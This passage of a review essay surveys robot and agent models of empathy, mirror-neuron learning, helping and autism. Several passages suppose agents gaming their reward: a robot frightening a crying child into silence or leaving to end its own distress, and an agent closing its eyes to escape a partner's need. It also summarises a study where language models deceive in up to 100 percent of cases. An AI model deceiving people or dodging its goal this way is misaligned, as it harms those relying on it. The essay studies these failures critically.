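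Nobody has yet shown the later steps in a robot. The step from one's own pain to another's at least has some support in the evidence from people who cannot feel pain. The step from empathy to morality is much harder to support, and Asada's own stages give a reason to doubt it, since they end in envy and schadenfreude. In 2026, Lim and Yalçin still wrote that fuller emotional development would require extensive learning, from low-level feelings up to complex expressions and concepts.

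They also doubt that anyone should try, for two reasons. Building a robot that can feel pain may amount to inflicting pain on it, and they ask whether the benefit could justify that. A robot driven to reduce its own pain also has something like a survival instinct, and it might want to get rid of whatever causes the pain, which could include the people who come to it for empathy.

A designer could answer the first objection by saying that the "pain" is only a number, like the d of an overheated motor. That is probably true of every robot described so far, but this answer is awkward for Asada, whose hypothesis is about conscious minds. A robot that does not feel the number is not hurt, but is also no closer to knowing what pain is like. If the robot does feel it, it may understand us better, but its makers would be responsible for its pain. A more modest designer can avoid the dilemma by claiming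 only that the number helps a robot recognise and respond to distress, which an experiment could test without settling whether the robot feels anything.

Lim and Yalçin mention that robots, unlike people, can build on one another's learning. That might reduce the harm, since one robot could have the painful experiences and pass on what it learned to thousands of others. But if those robots also inherited the capacity for pain, thousands of robots would be able to suffer.

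The second objection applies whether or not the robot is conscious, because a motive to keep a variable within bounds affects behaviour either way. A Roomba that heads for its charger already has such a motive, but the objection becomes more serious when the motive is combined with emotional contagion. Suppose a crying child raises a robot's distress from 0 to 5. Comforting the child would bring it back to 0, but so would leaving the room or switching off the microphone, and both of those use less battery. A designer could block those options one at a time, or tie the robot's distress so closely to the child's that it lasts as long as hers does, wherever the robot goes. But the closer that tie, the stronger the robot's motive to stop the crying by any means, including frightening the child into silence if noise is its only measure of her distress.

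## Learning from not telling self and other apart

A baby can see its own hands, so copying a wave ought to be easier than copying a smile. But it still has to solve the correspondence problem for its hands, which means learning that its own wave and its mother's are the same movement even though they look different. The baby sees its own arm reaching away from it, but it sees its mother's arm from the front, with her head and shoulders moving as well. If she waves back, her wave also comes a moment after the baby's.

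Psychologists have given two main explanations of how infants match movements they see with movements they feel. Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore proposed that infants are born able to compare the two. Cecilia Heyes and her colleagues proposed that infants learn the link by association. *Where do mirror neurons come from?* describes this second view, in which the brain cells that respond to the sight of an action at first have no systematic connection to the cells that produce it. The connections grow when a person sees and performs the same action at about the same time and one event predicts the other. Babies get this experience when they watch their own hands and when adults copy them.

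Nagai, Kawai and Asada (2011), in *Emergence of mirror neuron system*, objected that the associative model oversimplifies what the learner sees, and so cannot separate self from others. They kept the association but gave the learner poor eyesight that improves over time. A baby who sees only a blur may mistake its mother's wave for its own and link both to the same motor command. When its sight sharpens, it can tell the two waves apart, but the motor command stays linked to both.

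### A robot with blurred vision

The set-up and numbers come from a companion paper in Japanese, Kawai, Nagai and Asada (2011), *視覚の精緻化が導くミラーニューロンシステムの発達モデル*. A baby-like humanoid called M3-Neony faced an experimenter. Each could make six gestures by waving the right hand, the left hand or both, up and down or side to side. The robot chose its gestures at random. The experimenter responded two or three seconds later, copying the robot 30 percent of the time and choosing at random otherwise.

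The robot's cameras registered only movement. At first the program added up the movement in each of four directions across the whole picture and the whole gesture, so four numbers described a wave. The second stage used 4 regions of the picture, 8 directions and 2 time periods, giving 64 numbers, and the third used 9 regions, 18 directions and 4 periods, giving 648. With 648 numbers, the program could represent the delay in the experimenter's wave and the movement of his head, which it could not do with four. Infants also seem poor at noticing delays. *Perceptual Development Triggered by its Self-Organization in Cognitive Learning* (Kawai, Nagai and Asada, 2012) cites a report that 5-month-olds have difficulty telling a live image of themselves from one delayed by two seconds.

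The program grouped similar sights into clusters and connected the clusters to motor commands by a Hebbian rule:

wᵢⱼ(t + 1) = wᵢⱼ(t) + α(vᵢ) × β(mⱼ),

where wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between visual cluster i and command j. The value of β is 1 if the robot has just carried out command j and 0 if it has not. The value of α depends on the distance d between cluster i and the cluster that best fits what the robot sees:

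α = a exp(−aπd²) − (a − 1) exp(−(a − 1)πd²).

With the parameter a set to 20, as in the experiment, the best-fitting cluster gains 1. A cluster 0.05 away gains about 0.73, while one 0.2 away loses about 0.13. The rule strengthens similar sights together and weakens somewhat different ones. When sharper vision splits a cluster in two, each half starts with a copy of the old connections.

A simplified example shows why it helps not to tell self and other apart. Suppose only the best-fitting cluster changes, and the robot can tell the six gestures apart but not who is making them. Its partner moves at random. In 36 rounds the robot makes each gesture six times, and each time the partner responds with a different one of the six. For the right-hand wave cluster, the connection to the matching command gains 6 from the rounds in which the robot sees its own wave and 1 from the round in which the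 partner makes the same gesture, for a total of 7. The cluster's connection to each of the other five commands is 1. When the cluster splits, the half that represents the partner's wave inherits these strengths.

If the robot had seen sharply from the start, the partner's right-hand wave would have had its own cluster, with a strength of 1 for every command, and the robot could not have identified which of its own gestures matched. With blurred vision, it learns the match from a partner who never tries to copy it, because the two waves look alike. This is the main advance on Heyes's account, in which the learner depends on being copied to link other people's actions to its own.

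The real robot's first stage was probably too coarse to do all of this. It treated the whole picture as one region, so a left-hand wave looked much like a right-hand wave, and the robot could have learned to tell up-and-down from side-to-side movement but little else. Much of the finer matching must have formed later, as its vision improved.

### What the comparison found

The researchers trained the robot's program on 120 recorded examples, ten of each gesture by each partner, over 350 learning steps. The program's vision sharpened after it had received 70 different examples, and again after 105. The researchers compared it with a program that had sharp vision throughout.

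Both versions connected the sight of the robot's own gestures to the right commands, but only the version with maturing vision also connected the experimenter's gestures to the matching commands. By the end, it had separate clusters for almost all of its own movements and the experimenter's. The robot could then imitate a sequence of two hand gestures after a delay. Nagai (2012) wrote in *A Developmental Origin of the Mirror Neuron System* that the robot without visual development did not obtain the correspondence at all. The Japanese paper presents the connections as shaded maps and gives no success rate, so it is hard to judge how reliably the robot would have chosen the right gesture.

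The designers also built part of the result into the program, which copies the old connections whenever a cluster splits, so the link survives as vision sharpens. Infants' brains may do something similar, but the designers assumed this without testing it.

Copied links can still weaken relative to others, but a longer period of poor vision should reduce this. In the example above, another 36 rounds with sharp vision would change the strengths of the partner's connections from 7 against 1 to 8 against 2, so the correct link would go from seven times as strong as the others to only four times. If the blurred period had lasted 180 rounds, the same 36 rounds would change the strengths from 35 against 5 to 36 against 6, and the correct link would still be six times as strong.

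Kawai and colleagues found this in 2012, with a partner who actually moved at random. They sharpened vision through 21 levels and measured how much stronger the correct links were than the others, averaged over 20 trials. Among fixed schedules, those that started slowly and then sped up did better than those that improved steadily or started fast. In another version, vision sharpened whenever the number of clusters had stayed the same for a set number of steps. When that number was at least five, this version also started slowly, and they report that it gave clearer links sooner than the other methods.

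This is a rare direct test of developmental staging, and it suggests that the timing of the stages matters. It does not show that vision has to mature, because the benefit may come simply from having a blurred view. A robot with both a blurred and a sharp view of the same scene from the start might use the blurred view to match gestures and the sharp one to tell who made them. Neither experiment included such a robot.

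Another experiment is less informative about blur. In *The Role of Temporal Variance in Motions*, Baraglia, Nagai and colleagues (2012) used the child android Affetto, whose air-powered joints make the timing of its movements vary. Its gestures overlapped more with the experimenter's, and the links were stronger, than when the timing varied less. But the experimenter copied every gesture, so ordinary association could have produced the links even with sharp vision.

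Asada describes the 2011 model as "not empathic development but behavioral (imitation) development". But he includes it in his sequence because he sees a strong link between imitation and empathy.

The method works only for movements that the learner can see itself make, so learning about facial expressions still requires something like caregiver mirroring. Voices are more promising because a baby hears its own cry while it is distressed. If its hearing were too coarse to tell its own cry from another baby's, the other baby's cry could come to evoke distress too. But this learning would have to happen within days of birth to explain contagious crying in newborns.

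### Mirroring as prediction

*Predictive learning* (Nagai, 2019) later placed the model in a broader theory, in which an infant's brain uses current sensations and a copy of the motor command to predict what the infant will sense and do next.

The infant can reduce its prediction error by learning to predict better. Its own hand soon becomes almost perfectly predictable, while other people remain only moderately predictable. A toy may be easy to predict while the infant is holding it and hard to predict otherwise. Nagai suggests that infants use these differences to tell themselves, other people and objects apart.

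The infant can also reduce prediction error by acting. If it has learned to predict from its own movements, seeing someone start a familiar action will call up the command it would use to do the same. Carrying out that command makes the prediction come true, and an observer sees imitation. On this account, the infant can imitate without wanting to be like the other person.

Nagai prefers this to contingency learning because the predicted sensations and movements can serve as the input for the next prediction. The learner can then predict several steps ahead, and it can combine sight, touch and sound. She counts the 2011 model as a form of prediction because it also learns regularities between sensing and moving. This stretches the term, because the 2011 rule never calculates an error. It strengthens a connection whether or not the robot expected what it saw.

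Seker, Ahmetoglu and colleagues (2021), in *Imitation and Mirror Systems in Robots through Deep Modality Blending Networks*, built a system that does make predictions and has no period of poor vision. Nagai and Asada were among the co-authors. A simulated robot arm pushed or grasped an object on a table 50 times each, approaching it from different directions, while a camera recorded the scene. A neural network turned the images and the arm's joint angles into two summaries of the same length and mixed them:

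R = p × R(image) + (1 − p) × R(joints).

The proportion p changed at random between 0 and 1 during training. The network had to use the mixture R to predict both the image and the joint angles at another moment in the action. Since neither source was always available, it learned to give matching summaries to an image and joint angles from the same moment. After training, it could predict a whole movement, including the joint angles, from one image.

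The researchers then showed it a second robot on another side of the table, although it had trained only on its own actions. When the other robot pulled the object towards itself, the network predicted that its own arm would pull the object towards its own body. When they removed the other robot's arm and body from the picture, leaving only the hand, it predicted a movement that would send the object in the same direction across the table. With the other robot's base back in view, the network again predicted a pull. These are two ways of imitating someone, by making the same movement relative to one's own body or by having the same effect on the object.

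To find out what the joint angles contributed, Seker and colleagues trained ten networks on images and joint angles and ten on images alone, then tested each network on two scenes. The networks trained with joint angles produced the mirror-like response in all 20 of their tests, and the image-only networks produced it in 10 of their 20. The researchers had chosen the two scenes because the response had already appeared in them, so the perfect score shows that the response survives retraining but is little evidence about other scenes. When the image-only networks failed, they produced distorted pictures or made the arm disappear, which may reflect poor image prediction more than a failure to match self and other.

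This network never had to distinguish self from other, because its training contained only one agent. It matched the other robot's action to its own without blurred vision, probably helped by the similarity of the two robots' bodies. Poor vision may be more useful for matching a human with a baby-sized robot, since they look less alike. The same line of research has since turned to differences in build. dblp's *BibTeX records* list a 2024 paper by Hakan Aktas, Nagai, Asada and others on learning correspondences between differently shaped robots from task demonstrations.

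Computer vision researchers have also pursued the idea that poor early vision can help. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains vision models on videos that change from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp, as a baby's sight does. It studies how machines learn to see objects, so it does not test Nagai's claim about self and other.

### Do newborns imitate, and what do mirror neurons do?

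Meltzoff and Moore reported in 1977 that babies two to three weeks old copied adults who stuck out their tongues or opened their mouths. If this is right, infants have some links between seeing and doing long before they could learn them from blurred views of waving hands. In 2016 Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues tested infants repeatedly over their first nine weeks. They found no reliable imitation when they compared how often infants made each gesture after seeing it and after seeing something else.

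Meltzoff and other researchers replied that the procedure was likely to suppress imitation. They reanalysed the data and reported that the infants did copy tongue protrusion. Oostenbroek's group stood by its conclusion. Even if the reanalysis is correct, tongue protrusion is weak evidence of a general ability to imitate, because young babies also stick out their tongues at other things that interest them.

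Researchers disagree about where mirror neurons come from and what they do. *The Mirror Neuron System*, a review by Casile, Caggiano and Ferrari (2011), described basic questions about these cells as still open. Heyes argues that if cells come to respond to both seeing and doing through ordinary association, their existence is no evidence that evolution produced them for understanding others. Gregory Hickok questions their function, noting that some people with brain damage can no longer perform an action but still recognise it when someone else does it. This is difficult to explain if recognising an action requires the ability to simulate it.

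Nagai's and Seker's models learn the link, so they do not assume that newborns can imitate. The same is true of Watanabe's robot and the Cergy robots, which learned what faces mean from people who copied them. Oostenbroek's result makes such models more interesting, since infants who cannot imitate at birth must acquire the ability somehow, but it does not show that they acquire it through poor eyesight. Kawai and his co-authors acknowledged in 2011 that biologists had not confirmed this part of their hypothesis.

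Asada's wider theory depends more on the disputed claims. He suggests copying movements leads to emotional contagion, and describes the human system for this as "fairly hardwired" or at least working very early in life. If newborns cannot imitate, the first step in his sequence also has to be learned. His proposal about artificial pain likewise relies on a mirror system that responds to other people's pain, but he does not show how a robot would get one.

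Hickok's objection applies even to robots that learn the link between seeing a movement and making it. When Nagai's robot sees a wave and activates its own command for waving, it has matched the movement but hasn't determined whether the person is greeting someone or calling for help.

### Whose distress is it?

A robot that treats another's actions as its own will also make mistakes. Nagai gives the example of a person who tries to pull a toy car towards himself. A robot that has not learned to separate self from other would try to finish the action by pulling the car towards its own body.

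The same confusion would be worse with feelings. Suppose a person cuts her finger and a robot catches her distress. If the robot takes the distress for its own, it might rest its motors, return to its charger or look for its caregiver, none of which would help her. Hoffman thought babies in their first year were in a similar position. A baby that takes another child's distress for its own has reason to comfort only itself. Early confusion may therefore help a learner share a feeling, but the learner has to tell itself and others apart before sharing can lead it to help.

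Timing can help a robot tell its own movements from someone else's. The robot in *Self Detection In Robots* learns how long after giving a command it sees the resulting movement. It can then classify a movement as its own if it appears after that delay, and otherwise as someone else's. Feelings are harder to tell apart, because fear caught from someone else changes the same internal state as the robot's own fear, and there may be no command to time it against. The robot would have to look for the cause. If its battery is full, its motors are cool and a frightened face has just appeared, the fear probably came from the face.

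A robot with this ability must also keep the shared feeling after identifying its source, or it would lose its emotional empathy. The 2011 model did the equivalent for gestures, learning to recognise a wave as someone else's while still activating its own command for waving. A version that activated distress instead of a waving command would meet the definition of emotional empathy, but it would need another way to form the link between what it observes and its own distress.

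Self-other overlap can also be increased in language models that already tell the two apart. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) gave models pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model itself or a burglar called Bob wanted to steal something. They then trained the models to make their internal activity more similar for the two prompts. In a test where a model could protect a valuable object by sending Bob to the wrong room, deceptive answers fell from 73.6 to 17.3 percent in the smallest of three models, from 100 to 9.4 percent in the middle one and from 100 to 2.7 percent in the largest. The effect carried over well to two new scenarios in the larger models, but the smallest model's deception rate barely changed in one of them, a treasure hunt, where it was still 99.7 percent. The models could still say where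 Bob believed an object was, with 95 to 100 percent accuracy, so they had not just confused him with themselves. Carauleanu and colleagues acknowledge that their text scenarios are simple. The training also has no developmental stages, and it may teach something narrower than honesty. A model that tells Bob what it would tell itself answers honestly here because both want the same object, but answering that way could mislead someone who wanted something different.

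## From sharing a feeling to helping

An agent that catches someone's distress can relieve its own distress by helping, but also by looking away or leaving. The psychologist C. Daniel Batson distinguished two motives behind these choices. Personal distress is a wish to stop feeling bad. Empathic concern is a wish for the other person to be better off, and it counts as sympathy in the terms used here because it differs from what the other person feels. Either motive can lead someone to help, so helping alone doesn't reveal which motive a person had.

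In a 1981 experiment, Batson and his colleagues varied how easily participants could leave. Participants watched a student called Elaine receive what looked like electric shocks, and the experimenter asked whether they would take her place. Some expected to watch only the first two of ten rounds, so they could refuse and leave, while others expected to watch all ten. The researchers also encouraged some participants to feel for Elaine by telling them that her values and interests were much like their own.

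Most participants who thought Elaine was unlike them took her place if they would otherwise have to keep watching, but left if they could. Most of those who thought she was like them took her place either way. Robert Cialdini and others objected that people who feel for someone may become sad and help to cheer themselves up, since leaving would not end the sadness. Batson's group ran further experiments to answer this, and the argument went on for years. The objection is easier to settle for a robot, because researchers can read its reward function.

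The option to leave matters in the same way for the robot whose distress rose from 0 to 5 when a child cried. If comforting her takes 2 units of effort and leaving takes 1, relief minus effort is 3 for helping and 4 for leaving. If the robot were ten times as sensitive, the values would be 48 and 49, and it would still leave. Stronger emotional contagion doesn't make an agent more helpful if it has an easier way to end its distress. A reward for the other person's recovery would, because leaving doesn't help that person recover. If the recovery is worth 3 to the robot, the value of helping rises to 6, while leaving stays at 4.

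### Finishing someone else's action

Some helping may not need a shared feeling. *Prediction Error Minimization for Emergence of Altruistic Behavior* (Baraglia, Nagai and Asada, 2014) starts from experiments by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello, in which children as young as 14 months helped adults with out-of-reach objects for no reward. Empathy is one explanation, but in another study 18-month-olds helped spheres, which have no human-like body, to achieve a goal.

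Baraglia and his co-authors proposed that infants help to reduce prediction error. A child who sees a hand stretch towards a ball expects it to grasp the ball. If the hand falls short, the child can reduce the resulting error by completing the action.

Their model stores the actions it has seen as a tree of steps, such as reach, grasp, carry and put, together with the objects involved. When someone stops partway, it calculates

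PE = P × (1 − e^(−n)) × (1 − e^(T − t)),

where P is the probability of the most likely next step, n is how often the model has seen that step, T is how long the current step usually takes, and t is how long ago it began. The error stays at zero until t exceeds T. If it rises above 0.6, the model carries out the predicted step itself.

Suppose the next step has a probability of 0.8, the model has three examples of it, and the current step usually takes two seconds. The error is 0.48 after three seconds, so the model waits, and rises to 0.66 after four, so it acts. If the probability were 0.6 or less, the model would never act, no matter how long the person struggled.

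The researchers tested the model on symbols, without a robot or a camera. They combined six basic movements with eight objects and conditions, such as a ball or an opened box, to make 14 actions. The model first observed successful actions, then actions that failed because an object was out of reach or something was in the way. After the least training (four actions, once each), it acted on 9.5 percent of the failures and never helped. After the most (14 actions, four times each), it acted on 55 percent of the failures and helped in 19 percent of them.

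These last percentages fit 42 failed actions, in which the model acted 23 times and helped eight times. Twelve of the 15 unhelpful attempts failed because the step it predicted was not the one that would have helped. For example, someone who can't reach a ball needs another person to hand it over, but the next step in her own action is to grasp it. Baraglia and colleagues attribute much of the poor performance after limited training to out-of-reach objects. This is awkward for a theory of infant helping, because these are the cases in which 14-month-olds already help.

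The model learned which steps tend to follow which. The designers fixed the list of movements, the threshold and the rule that the only response to an error is to carry out the predicted step, so the model could not look away instead. If a learner kept updating its predictions, then after enough failures it would predict that the person would fail, and the error would disappear without the learner carrying out the step.

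The equation has no term for anyone's feelings. The model would help a burglar open a window, or complete an action that someone had stopped on purpose. It would do nothing for a person who was crying, because there would be no unfinished action to complete. *State Prediction for Development of Helping Behavior in Robots* (Baraglia, Nagai and Asada, 2015) explicitly contrasts its hypothesis with models based on emotional contagion.

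Their hypothesis is closer to what psychologists call goal alignment, in which an infant adopts another's goal as its own. Goal alignment doesn't require telling self from other, but a robot that can't do so may finish another's action for its own benefit, as in Nagai's example of the toy car.

Acting to make predictions come true is also central to active inference, a wider theory of the brain. Researchers are still exploring what the theory implies for empathy. For example, *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) uses simulated agents.

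### Rescue as pain relief

In the second approach, an agent helps because it shares another's pain. Feng, Zeng and Lu (2022) based the task in *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task* on an experiment in which rats learned to open a container and free a trapped companion.

Agent A first explores a small grid world alone. If it hits a dangerous object, its controls go wrong, so a command to move right moves it left. It then fails to predict its position. This failure counts as artificial pain in the model, and A turns from green to red. A can see its own colour, much as a baby can hear its own cry.

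A's neural network has 40 neurons for emotion, 50 for expression and 40 for perception. The designers fixed the connections between emotion and expression, and A has to learn the connections from perception to expression. Its learning rule depends on timing. If a perception neuron fires 5 milliseconds before an expression neuron, the connection between them grows by

0.25 × e^(−5/10) ≈ 0.15.

If it fires 5 milliseconds after, the connection shrinks by only 0.006. Agent A sees red about 200 milliseconds after its expression neurons start to fire. Those neurons are still firing then, so they become linked to the sight of red. After 100 rounds of training, seeing another red agent activates A's own pain neurons.

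The network also includes neurons that fire when A expresses pain but not when it sees another agent do so. The designers made the sight of a colour inhibit these neurons, and learning strengthened the inhibition. As a result, seeing another agent in pain can put A in pain without turning it red, and its network responds differently to its own pain and to another's. This brings A closer to emotional empathy than Watanabe's robot was, although the designers built in much of the distinction between self and other.

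In the rescue task, agent B wanders through a danger zone until it gets hurt. The switch that opens a way out is on A's side of the wall. A catches B's pain, moves around and eventually touches the switch by accident. B escapes and turns green, and A's pain stops. A treats this relief as an intrinsic reward and learns by reinforcement to go straight to the switch.

Feng and colleagues show that the mechanism can produce a rescue, but they report no success rate and no comparison with an agent that doesn't share pain. As they describe the task, agent A also has no way to escape except by helping, because only the switch changes the colour it sees. This is like Batson's difficult-escape condition, in which distressed people also help. If a second switch lowered a screen in front of B, agent A would get the same relief from either switch and would probably learn to use the closer one.

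Zeng's group later gave the agent a reason not to help. In *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms*, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024) had A lose a point for every step and earn 10 for reaching its own target, while helping B could mean a detour. They varied A's empathy by inhibiting some of its emotion neurons, and measured it by how strongly the remaining ones fired. Once training had settled, A helped in every episode at an empathy level of 95 percent, in five to nine of every ten at 70 percent, and in three to six at 45 percent. At 20 percent or below, it never helped. Agents with high empathy helped at any distance, while those in the middle helped mostly when the detour was short.

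Zhao and colleagues compare this correlation with findings that more empathic people give more weight to others' interests. In the model, however, the correlation follows from the reward, which adds the relief from shared distress to the points for A's own task. The designers amplified the relief so that A would put others first, on the principle of "Never remaining indifferent to others in distress". A began to help once relief made up 47.3 percent of the total reward. If the rest is the 10 points for A's own target, the relief had to be worth about 9 points.

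The equations also allow A to get used to B's distress. The reward signal is the gap between the actual and expected firing of A's dopamine neurons, and the expected level moves a fifth of the way towards the actual level at each update. If B's distress continues, the penalty for ignoring it shrinks to about a tenth of its original size after ten updates, though A would still be rewarded for relieving B.

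A related model by the same group shows that a count of rescues can be misleading. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, based their task on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a water vat to save a child inside. An agent must cross a grid containing vats, some with a person trapped inside. It gains 1 for reaching its goal, loses 0.01 for each step, and can smash any vat next to it.

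This agent judges the person's situation by imagining itself in the same place, not by catching the person's distress. It uses what it has learned from its own experience, which can include getting trapped in a vat. The designers added one reward term for the person's situation and another that discourages needless damage.

In an ablation, the researchers removed these terms. When the trapped person was away from the agent's route, the agent rescued the person in 99.8 percent of episodes with both terms and in none without them. But when the vat stood on the shortest path to the goal, the agent with neither term still rescued the person in 98.7 percent of episodes, because it smashed the vat to get through. The agent with both terms again scored 99.8 percent in that layout, so an observer could hardly have told the two apart by counting rescues.

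### Coupling one agent's needs to another's

Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man asked what kind of link between two agents would make one of them share food. Their first task in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) is based on de Waal's observation that capuchin monkeys share food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food, and the other, the Partner, cannot reach it or take any action. At each step, the Possessor either eats or passes food to the Partner.

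Each agent's energy is high or low. At each step, high energy has a 10 percent chance of dropping unless the agent eats, and low energy stays low until the agent eats. The Possessor's drive, which measures how far the agent is from its preferred state, is 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when its energy is low. The Possessor's reward is the fall in its drive from one step to the next.

Yoshida and Man compared four versions. In the first, the Possessor knew and cared only about its own energy. In the second, which they call cognitive empathy, it could also observe the Partner's energy. In the third, affective empathy, it could not observe the Partner's energy but had a combined drive,

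D = D(own) + 0.5 × D(partner).

The fourth had both the observation and the combined drive.

Across 20 runs of each version, only the two with the combined drive learned to keep both agents fed. The Possessor that only observed the Partner's hunger rarely passed food. With a combined drive but no observation, the Possessor passed food often and indiscriminately. With both, it passed food more selectively, when the Partner was hungry.

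When the Possessor's energy is high and the Partner's is low, passing food lowers the combined drive by half of 2.94, or 1.47. The Possessor also forgoes a meal and so risks a drop in its own energy, for an average loss of 0.29. Looking one step ahead, passing therefore gains about 1.18, while eating gains nothing. Without the coupling, only the loss of 0.29 remains, so sharing is never worthwhile. Yoshida and Man acknowledge that they could have predicted this from the rules, since eating is always best for a Possessor whose drive depends only on its own energy.

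A third environment, an open field, is more informative. Both agents could move, gather food and pass it on, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it. A self-interested agent might therefore benefit from keeping its partner alive. Yet the agents did not learn to help without coupling, even when they could observe each other's energy. When they were coupled, one fetched food for its immobile partner and got it moving again.

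The agents learned when to gather, eat and pass food, but the designers fixed the coupling and its weight of 0.5. In the third version, the Partner's hunger affects the Possessor's reward, but the Possessor does not sense it. Yoshida and Man call this empathy, but it is hard to distinguish from a fixed empathy reward, in which the designer adds others' estimated welfare to what the agent is trying to maximize.

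The next version came closer to the robots that learn from their own feelings. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) gave each agent an expression of five numbers, which a fixed network produced from the agent's energy. The Possessor no longer had direct access to the Partner's energy. It learned to decode its own energy from its own expression, then applied the same decoder to the Partner's expression.

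In a task where the Possessor had to carry food along a row of five squares, both agents survived for an average of about 350 steps when the Possessor could interpret the Partner's expression but had no coupling. They survived for 2,147 steps with coupling alone, and for 2,812 when the Possessor could also observe the interpreted expression. Training the decoder clearly helped in this last version, since survival fell to 1,182 steps without it. With coupling alone, the agents survived for 1,628 steps with an untrained decoder, and the results varied so much between runs that the benefit of training is uncertain. Yoshida and Man had not expected an untrained decoder to work at all, and suggest it may have worked because energy varied continuously in this task.

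This experiment avoids the correspondence problem because the Possessor receives its own expression as numbers in the same form as the Partner's, and both agents express the same energy level in exactly the same way. But a robot doesn't express a low battery the way a person expresses hunger. To learn to read people, a robot would need something like caregiver mirroring in place of these assumptions.

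### Does a helper need to be vulnerable?

The coupling experiments are connected to a broader proposal by Leonardo Christov-Moore, Man, Damasio and others. In *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023), they argued that a robot that can only work out what people feel may behave like a sociopath, who understands suffering without being moved by it. They proposed building robots that are vulnerable themselves and share others' feelings, so that a person's suffering would matter to the robot in something like the way its own does.

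Yoshida and Man's results support the part about sharing, since knowing about the partner's hunger had no effect until that hunger affected the Possessor's reward. They are much weaker evidence about vulnerability, which Yoshida and Man define as a loop in which an agent in poor condition becomes worse at looking after itself. Only the open field had such a loop, because an agent with too little energy could not move. In the other two tasks, a hungry Possessor could act as well as a full one until the episode ended, yet coupling produced sharing there too. An ablation that kept the coupling but let hungry agents move freely would show whether vulnerability contributes anything.

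Having its own needs can also make an agent less generous. In the first task, when both agents are hungry, eating lowers the Possessor's combined drive by 2.94, while feeding the Partner lowers it by only 1.47, so the Possessor does better by feeding itself first. A robot without needs would not face that conflict. But the 2025 Possessor could learn to recognise another's hunger only because it had been hungry itself, so vulnerability may be more useful for recognising another's state than for caring about it.

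### Giving the agent a way out

None of these experiments includes Batson's easy escape, but adding one would be simple. In the 2025 version, the Possessor sees the Partner's expression at every step. Suppose it could close its eyes and treated an unseen Partner as having no needs. In the task with five squares, the ideal energy is 0, drive is the square of the energy's distance from that ideal, and the reward is 100 times the fall in drive. If the Partner's energy is −0.6, its drive is 0.36, and half of that counts towards the Possessor's own drive.

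One meal raises the Partner's energy to −0.5 and earns the Possessor

100 × 0.5 × (0.36 − 0.25) = 5.5.

Closing its eyes earns the agent 100 × 0.5 × 0.36 = 18, and it keeps the food. It would lose the same 18 by opening them again, so it would have a reason to keep them shut. A coupled agent could therefore fail Batson's test while performing well in every task that Yoshida and Man set it.

A designer could prevent this by giving the agent a memory, so that it kept counting the Partner's last known state until it had evidence of a change. Turning away would then bring no immediate relief. The agent would also have to predict that a hungry Partner gets hungrier with time, because otherwise it could still avoid the effects of any further decline by staying away.

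## Robot models of autism and atypical development

Zhao and colleagues made an agent less helpful by inhibiting some of its emotion neurons. Researchers who study atypical development make similar changes to explain differences between people. They alter one parameter of a model, let it learn or act, and compare its behavior with a known condition. If the model correctly describes how an ability develops, at least one such change should reproduce a known developmental difference. Horii reasoned this way when he compared his network without touch value to people who cannot feel pain.

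Most of these models concern autism, a developmental condition that affects social communication and often involves repetitive behaviour, a strong preference for routine and unusual sensitivity to sounds, lights or textures. The robot takes the place of the autistic person so that researchers can test a theory about what causes the behaviour. Therapy robots, by contrast, are teaching aids for autistic children.

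### Smith's four imbalances

The psychologist Adam Smith made the proposal most directly about empathy. According to Asada, who drew on it in his 2015 article, Smith listed seven possible relationships between cognitive and emotional empathy, from a single inseparable system to two separate ones. He favoured two separable systems that complement each other, which would allow a person to have a lot of one kind of empathy and little of the other. Smith linked each of these combinations to part of a known condition.

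| Cognitive empathy | Emotional empathy | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Autism |
| High | Low | Antisocial personality disorder |
| Low | Low | Schizoid personality disorder |
| High | High | Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that often makes people very sociable |

According to Smith's hypothesis, an autistic person may feel someone's distress strongly but struggle to work out what it is about. This contradicts the popular idea that autistic people have no empathy.

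Asada called the scheme "suggestive" for designing a module that would control a robot's emotional sensitivity and cognitive ability. He assumed that the robot could already tell self from other and had some control over its emotions. He did not build the module in that paper, so the imbalance remained a hypothesis.

Building a robot that shares feelings but struggles with perspective-taking would not have been much of a test, because the designer would have put the imbalance there by setting each ability separately. A developmental explanation would have to start from a single earlier difference, perhaps in how a child learns from surprises, and show that it leaves shared feeling intact while making perspective-taking harder.

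### How much a surprise should count

Predictive theories of autism propose an early difference of this kind. Like Nagai's account of how infants separate self from other, they assume that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and learns from its errors. But some errors are only noise. If a patch of seabed moves in clear water, it is probably a flatfish, but in murky water the movement may mean nothing.

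Precision is how much weight a prediction error gets. It should be high when the information is reliable, so researchers define it as the inverse of the variance. Suppose someone expects a ball at position μ and sees it at x. The best estimate of where it really is would be

μ + w(x − μ), where w = πₛ / (πₛ + πₚ).

Here πₛ is the precision of what she sees and πₚ is the precision of what she expects. Suppose she expects the ball at 0 centimetres and sees it at 10. If the two precisions are equal, her estimate is 5 centimetres. If sight is nine times as precise as expectation, her estimate is 9, and if expectation is nine times as precise as sight, it is 1.

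In 2012 Elizabeth Pellicano and David Burr proposed that autistic people rely less on their expectations. Lawson, Rees and Friston described this as an imbalance between the precision of sensory evidence and that of prior beliefs in *An aberrant precision account of autism* (2014). Sander Van de Cruys and colleagues argued that autistic people give prediction errors too much weight and cannot easily reduce it, so accidental differences keep drawing their attention. Routines would then be a way to make the world predictable, and other people would be especially tiring because they rarely do anything exactly the same way twice.

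### A robot that could not change its game

In *A Neurorobotics Simulation of Autistic Behavior Induced by Unusual Sensory Precision* (2018), Idei, Murata and colleagues tried to produce rigid behaviour by changing precision alone. NAO, a small humanoid robot, sat at a table and rolled a ball with an experimenter. Its neural network learned four routines from recordings: returning the ball on the right, returning it on the left, rolling it alone, and moving its arms up and down while the experimenter played alone.

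The network predicted its joint angles and the ball's position, along with the variance v of each. It learned by minimising

L = ½ ln(2πv) + (x − y)² / 2v,

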